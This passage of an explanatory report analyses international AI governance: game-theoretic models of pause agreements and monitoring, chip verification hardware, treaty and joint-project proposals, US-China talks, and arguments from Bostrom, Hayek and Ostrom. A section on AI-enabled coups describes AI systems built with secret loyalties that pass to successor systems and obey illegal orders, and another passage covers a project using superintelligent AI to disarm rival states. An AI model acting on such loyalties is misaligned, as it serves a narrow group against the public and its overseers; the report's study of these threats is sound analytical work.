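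Chips and models have drawbacks as rewards. A country that makes CFCs needs buyers, but a state can race with chips it already owns and use the resulting AI at home. Chips sold as a reward also help the buyer race if it later breaks the treaty, and access to advanced models may help it copy the methods used to build them. Market access does not have this problem, but cutting off trade would do great harm to both the United States and China.

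The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but the restrictions do not depend on whether China paces its AI development. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November 2026. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China was ordering few of them while it built its own chip industry. If Washington offered to lift the restrictions in return for verified limits on AI development, China would have a reason to accept, though that reason will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

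### How quickly a rival could catch up

States that want to pause also need to know whether they could respond in time if a rival cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading state and a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

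The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6%, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research adds a steady amount *a* per month and the initial gap is *G*, the follower needs ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months to catch a leader that has stopped. If diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's initial progress, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up.

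The leader could therefore pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtook it. Gan estimates that if the leader spent those months on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would be 29%, compared with 80% if both states raced throughout.

Other domestic measures can increase global risk. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. Another requires researchers to use an older model, much like the waiting period Amodei has proposed. If we ignore the follower, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68%. The table shows the global risk when the follower is racing too.

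| Leader's policy | Global risk if the danger ends when the first state finishes | Global risk if both states continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research on capability and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The ceiling and the older-model rule raise global risk only if the first state to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by intervening against the other, as the middle column assumes. Risk rises in that case because the rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, and it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If both states continue to the end, the ceiling makes almost no difference and the older-model rule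 helps slightly.

### Why an agreement may not last

If both states pause, neither falls behind, but each is tempted to resume in secret. In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. If the state that paused discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore brings no gain on average if the chance of discovery in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

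This chance of discovery depends on monitoring, which reduces each state's payoff. In the example, monitoring that produces *m* findings a month reduces it by 27*m*. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so a shorter window requires more monitoring for the same chance. Each state gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, so neither will accept a reduction larger than that. Within that limit, monitoring can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

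The window starts at 12 months, the time the follower initially needs to catch up. During the pause, neither state's AI advances, but their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later has more computing power for its secret programme, so it needs less time to reach the leader's level.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each state of enough monitoring |
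|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

At month 18.9, the window falls to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. After that, the states could still deter cheating, but neither would be willing to pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation is possible only until month 10.9. If the states also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, pausing becomes safer and worth more to both, and cooperation is possible until month 25.5.

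Agreement is harder between closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. In that case, no agreement is possible unless monitoring is cheaper.

Monitoring that would deter a rational state from cheating may still be too weak to stop a state that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of discovery, such a state would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, each state would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

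### What the dates depend on

These dates are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth rate of computing power for illustration. He also assumes the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If this window also shrank, cooperation might be possible only until month 12.4.

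The risk of catastrophe if both states race is 40% in the example but 80% in the simulations. At 80%, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if the follower cheated, so the leader's threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and an agreement is possible between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, pausing is worth less to both states, and cooperation is possible only until month 0.1.

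The model also assumes that a secret advance is decisive once the follower overtakes the leader, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still finish first. Even where an agreement is possible, it is still an equilibrium for both states to race, as it was for two firms that were slow to detect each other's advances.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. A treaty that limited the production of new chips as well as their use would keep the window open longer.

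### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Scher and colleagues believe states could verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using supply records, power consumption and reports from whistleblowers. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to check whether chips were training new models or running existing models.

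Research is harder to monitor than chips because a few people can do it without a large building. It can also produce better algorithms, which can make a model more capable with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

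Inspections may also expose a state to attack. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who checks a data centre might learn how to sabotage it or what its military models can do, so a state may refuse any inspection thorough enough to satisfy its rival.

Gan's monitoring cost includes the resources used for monitoring but not this loss of security. At the start of his example, each state is 0.64 better off with an agreement than without one, after subtracting the monitoring cost. A state would refuse to sign if inspections harmed its security by more than that.

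Special hardware might let states prove compliance while revealing less. In *Part III* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe adding a security processor to AI chips. The processor could prove how a chip had been used or prevent certain uses. But each state might fear that its rival had put a hidden weakness in the design. Some people have speculated that the US National Security Agency did this with two encryption standards.

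Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take a random sample of finished devices for detailed testing. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, and about a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling would therefore work better against a large secret training run, which would need many compromised devices, than against the theft of a powerful model, which might need only one.

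The hardware also can't detect a hidden stockpile of ordinary chips, so states would still need a registry and intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie expect the threat of retaliation to deter violations that the system would detect. The hardware could make a violation easier to prove, but another state would still have to be willing to punish it.

### Who would punish a breach

Under the MIRI researchers' treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of a council governing a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could not train new models on that scale. Members could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

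These threats would probably work best against smaller countries. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would have to lead the effort to punish a nuclear-armed rival that could withstand a lot of economic pressure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its technological lead, and that inspections could expose secrets.

Plan A, by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, would let AI advance further before a pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. They would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and make their research transparent.

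In Gan's analysis, the main deterrent to breaking such a pause is the threat that the other state would resume development. This threat may not remain credible for five years, which is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in his main example. The pause would also begin when AI could already help greatly with a secret programme. To last, Plan A would therefore need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or verified safety research.

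States could also threaten sabotage without signing a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, attacks on its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage could deter a state even when the threat to resume racing would not, because carrying it out would stop a dangerous project and might reduce the risk of catastrophe.

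The threat is credible only if rivals can find and stop the project and are willing to risk war. Suppose sabotage in Gan's example would restore the joint pause, worth 2.5, but could start a war, worth −5. A state would prefer sabotage to a renewed race only if the chance of war were below 20%. AI tends to advance gradually, so rivals may disagree about when a project is dangerous enough to attack. A state could also start a war by mistaking an ordinary project for an attempt at domination.

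The threat of sabotage could also make a treaty harder to verify. A state that expects attacks on its data centres has a reason to hide their locations, which inspectors need to know.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these plans would require. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue".

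Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to require companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might be close to the most the two countries could achieve at present. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

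In November Bessent said the US and China would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

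The two countries that matter most are taking part, but their agreements commit them to little. None limits the training of more capable models. The promise about military decisions would be hard to verify, because armed forces keep their software secret. The incident channel could still help a future pause last. If a government could quickly explain a suspicious event, its rival would be less likely to resume racing over a false alarm. Gan's model does not include the danger of a false alarm restarting the race.

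The American chip restrictions could make a future pause easier or harder to sustain. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by 25% lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader longer to respond. But if the restrictions also make the leader more likely to win a race, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the period of possible cooperation shrinks from 18.9 months to 10.8.

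The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out a binding treaty for now.

Others want their governments to go much further. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. On 22 November 2026, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

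Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and propose building up to it in stages. They warn that delay could make a treaty harder to verify, because chips may spread to more places and more companies may learn to make them.

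## Placing development under one authority

States that cannot rely on one another to keep a treaty could hand some of their power to a common authority. An international regulator would leave developers separate but set limits for all of them and punish any that exceeded them. A joint project would go further, because it alone could build the most advanced systems. A singleton would have the final say over everything, including AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory.

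| Proposal | What it removes from the race | What power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| International regulator | The option of exceeding the limits, though developers still compete within them | Access to every developer, and penalties that even the strongest states cannot ignore |
| Joint project | Rival developers at the frontier | A ban on advanced training everywhere else |
| Singleton | Every rival that could start a race, in AI or anything else | More force than any opponent |

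A common model for an AI regulator is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It cannot punish a state itself, but it reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty. An AI regulator with the same powers could expose racing by either of these two leading countries but could not stop it.

If the five developers merged into a joint project, each decision to race would bring the project a gain of 10, but it would bear all 20 of the harm that falls on developers, so it would pace without the threat of a fine. It would still ignore the 20 that falls on the public. A separate developer races if its gain is above 4 and a merged project would race if its gain were above 20, but society benefits only if the gain is above 40. The project also needs the ban on outside training. Without it, the project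 is only a pact among its members, and if only three developers join, the other two keep racing.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom would even count a moral code that had spread everywhere, if its followers enforced it and favoured one another. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems.

A joint project could turn into a singleton without anybody planning it, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's board would decide its AI's aims. If the AI then became superintelligent fast enough, the project could disarm other states or sabotage their AI programmes before they could respond. A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government can take it over first. An alliance of governments is harder for outsiders to restrain, since it has more military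 power and may control the whole supply chain for chips.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom sets out an argument for a powerful world authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

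His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his version, anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. The first physicist to realise this could not persuade colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, and scientists elsewhere would discover the method anyway. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and metal, so the few people who wanted to destroy a city would be able to.

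Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

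Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from weapons that are easy to make by only 5% to 10%. We don't know how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, and the number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of people covers only 0.3 of one power of ten, which removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten and about 5% if it spans six.

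States would therefore have to catch people before they acted. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI programs would watch the recordings and alert human officers, who could send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, states could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. A world authority would also be necessary, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

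An AI race does not fit this case for surveillance very well. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with dangers that come from the incentives of a few powerful parties, for which he recommends global governance. He doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help and thinks it might worsen conflict between states. Surveillance would become more relevant if individuals could build dangerous AI. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take fewer than two after eight years. Inspectors who had watched data centres would then have to watch homes.

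### Replies to Bostrom

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. One example of a weapon that was never invented cannot show whether such a trend exists. Protective technologies may also arrive before the dangerous ones. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies but does not think this would be enough where destruction has a lasting advantage over defence.

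Bostrom acknowledges the most serious objection, that surveillance and world government could themselves be disastrous. Surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let a majority suppress unpopular ways of life, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The answer depends partly on how much surveillance would lower the chance of devastation and how much it would raise the chance of permanent tyranny, and nobody knows either number. If, for example, it lowered the chance of devastation from 10% to 2%, and permanent tyranny were equally bad, it would be worth having only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 8 percentage points.

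Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building such an authority may leave too little time. Decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited nuclear disarmament, although all sides accepted the danger, and a surveillance system takes years to build. He considers building one in advance, leaving it mostly unused, and requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. This would avoid some of the harm of constant surveillance, but a future government could still switch it on. Bostrom thinks the risk might be worth taking, because a system designed carefully in calm times could pre-empt a worse one built in a crisis.

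### Who restrains the authority?

A company that captured a world authority would face no other regulator, whereas one that captures a national regulator still faces those in other countries. The world authority's own leaders might also be a greater danger than the companies.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some could refuse. AI that replaces these people removes that obstacle. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, or insiders could build in secret loyalties that the systems then pass on to later systems they help create. A group could also keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

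Suppose a leader needs 100 officials to carry out an illegal order, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all 100 obey is about 0.6%. A hundred copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so if each copy has a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all 100 obey is close to 95%. Training the model to refuse such orders would reduce this chance, but the same leader may control the training. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of advanced capabilities. Both are easier if someone outside the project has the skill to check it.

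Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project with restraints built in from the start. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that no single country could take them.

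The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules to train it on, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree. This rule on founders could become the only limit on American control of major decisions. Forethought leaves 23% of the shares for later members, and companies could buy shares without votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to about 68%, which is more than two-thirds.

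Kill switches would give the smaller founders some power over the United States, but a founder could also shut the project down by accident or for selfish reasons. If each of nine countries had a 2% chance per year of stopping the project without good reason, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 17%. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse the arrangement and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

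None of these restraints would work against a project that had already become strong enough to ignore its members. Forethought proposes making the first agreement temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. This would avoid a rushed, permanent decision about how the world is governed, but whoever controlled the AI by then would have by far the strongest position in negotiating the new terms.

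### Mistakes that nobody corrects

A badly run state can lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them or copy what they do better. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no neighbours, so nothing outside would correct it. Surveillance could also prevent challenges from within and make its rule permanent. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce this danger.

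The same problem affects a single AI project. If its researchers rely on a flawed safety test, no competitor can show that another test would have caught the fault. Whether several projects would be safer depends on whether they could find and repair one another's mistakes in time. Suppose each project independently has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. If one mistake anywhere would be fatal, the formula for the unilateralist's curse again gives a 41% chance of disaster with five projects, against 10% with one. But if a sound project could repair the damage done by a faulty one, disaster would happen only if all five failed, a 0.001% chance.

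### Would states join?

The United States would give up some control over its most valuable technology by joining. Forethought argues that in return it would get money and researchers from its allies, and a secure supply of chips and chipmaking machines. The allies could also threaten to withhold these supplies. They might join because they would have even less influence over an American project that excluded them.

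China would have less reason to accept. Under Forethought's proposal, it would be invited to join later but not as a founder, so it would be agreeing to a ban on its own advanced AI training in favour of a project the United States largely controlled. Countries that stayed outside but respected the ban would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Those that broke the ban would lose all AI-related trade.

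That promise would not bind a project with overwhelming power, which could later break it and profit. Forethought recognises that fear of a world government might lead outsiders to steal the project's models, neglect safety or attack its data centres. Sharing profits would not remove this fear.

The United States proposed a similar authority for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have owned or controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed its penalties for violations. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which expected other members to outvote it, wanted the Americans to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

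States might more readily accept a project with a narrower monopoly. One proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that can do AI research, and encourage others such as forecasting. This would leave companies with more to sell and give outsiders less reason to fear the project. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate these capabilities, since a model good at reasoning and programming may also be good at AI research.

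### One Western project or several

A single country or alliance could centralise its own development without waiting for the rest of the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping several Western projects. Merging them would remove most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove any competition between those companies to raise safety standards.

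Centralising Western development could ease the race with China or intensify it. A project that pooled all Western chips might build a larger lead and then use it to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and politicians who had justified centralisation as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause. In the five-developer example, suppose four of the developers are Western and merge. Racing would bring their project 10 but do the four 16 in harm, a net loss of 6, so it paces. The fifth developer still gains 6 by racing. If beating that developer is worth more than 6 to the Western project, it races too.

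The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought expects it to be harder to steal from, but doubts that this would stop China, which would have the strongest motive to try.

Forethought is most concerned that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitors able to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Checks written into the project's rules would be easier to abandon than competition. Forethought tentatively concludes that one Western project would be worse than several, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

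That conclusion depends on debatable estimates. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it much higher would worry more about racing and less about concentrated power. Forethought also assumes that governments could regulate the race between Western companies. Two years later, the United States has a voluntary accord but no federal law that limits the pace of development, which makes the alternative to centralisation look worse than Forethought expected.

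Forethought's later work tentatively favours an international project, on the grounds that several governments can restrain one another. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

### Can a central authority know enough?

Even a well-meaning authority may lack the knowledge it needs, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 against central planning of the economy. Much useful knowledge concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is half empty or which machine is idle. Those who have it often cannot put it into words, and it changes before a planner could collect it. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions, with prices coordinating those decisions.

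In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that is easy to transmit, and it can process far more data than any human planner. A shopkeeper may once have known customers' tastes better than a distant executive, but a retailer's central system can now learn those tastes from its sales records.

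Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each manager decides how much effort to invest, and owning the café strengthens a manager's position when they divide the profits. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better, because headquarters gains nothing by owning the café and the manager loses a reason to work hard. If AI can transfer the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the cafés and direct both cafés jointly. Central ownership is then sure to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort and α is the share of that value a manager could obtain alone. If α is 20%, central ownership is sure to be better when joint direction raises the value by more than 60%.

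Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence of this shift in the growth of large firms and concentrated industries, though they describe conditions that would still favour local control. They warn that central control of the economy can lead to central control of politics.

People could still mislead an authority that had better data processing. A company that wants permission for a larger training run has a reason to understate the danger, and a person who values a pause may hide how much they value it. Some knowledge doesn't exist until people compete to find it, as Hayek argued in later work. For example, nobody knows which safety method is best before several teams have tried different ones. An authority that used advanced AI to gather its information would also depend on the kind of system it was supposed to supervise.

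The knowledge problem is much smaller for a regulator than for a joint project. A regulator that limits the size of training runs mainly has to count chips and check how developers use them, while a project with a monopoly also has to decide which systems to build and who may use them for what. Forethought suggests leaving some of these decisions to the market by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them.

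### Several overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric government, in which many authorities of different sizes share responsibility. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better at patrolling and answering calls, while large agencies were better suited to crime laboratories and training.

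AI could have a similar division of work. An international body could limit the largest training runs, national agencies could inspect companies, and local courts could hear claims from people harmed by AI. If one authority is captured or careless, another with overlapping powers may still catch a violation. If three authorities each independently have a 50% chance of noticing a violation, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. But overlap also makes wrongful bans more likely. If each authority independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, and any one of them can block it, the chance of a wrongful ban is 27%. Authorities may also leave expensive inspections to one another, and adding more of them does not help restrain a developer that none of them can reach.

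Ostrom also challenged the idea that people who share a resource must either ruin it or submit to an outside ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who caught a violator could keep half the fine. Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share, and a 2010 review of 91 studies by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás largely supported them.

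| Ostrom's condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly. Frontier developers are few, but newcomers can copy their methods, and nobody knows where the danger begins |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Mostly no. AI changes in months and laws in years |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | No. Companies lobby, but most of the world's public has no say |
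| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Partly. Evaluators now work inside two companies, but those companies chose them |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Partly. Europe can impose graduated fines, but a first violation could be decisive |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | No. Lawsuits are slow, and the United States and China have no common court |
| Governments respect the users' right to organise | Doubtful in the United States, where antitrust law may forbid a pact on pace |
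| Layers of organisation, from local to large | Partly. State, national and European bodies exist, but no world body limits development |

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption, and governments could choose the evaluators and reserve seats for the public on the bodies that write the rules. Creating a common court for the United States and China would be harder, because both would have to accept rulings against themselves.

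Penalties that start small are harder to adapt to AI. Ostrom's communities had between 50 and 15,000 members, most of whom expected their children to depend on the same resource. If somebody grazed too many cows one summer, the grass could recover, so the village could start with a warning and a light fine. AI developers can treat a late safety report or an incomplete test the same way, but not a secret training run that might give one of them a decisive lead. A system of self-government would need some way to stop that run before it finished.
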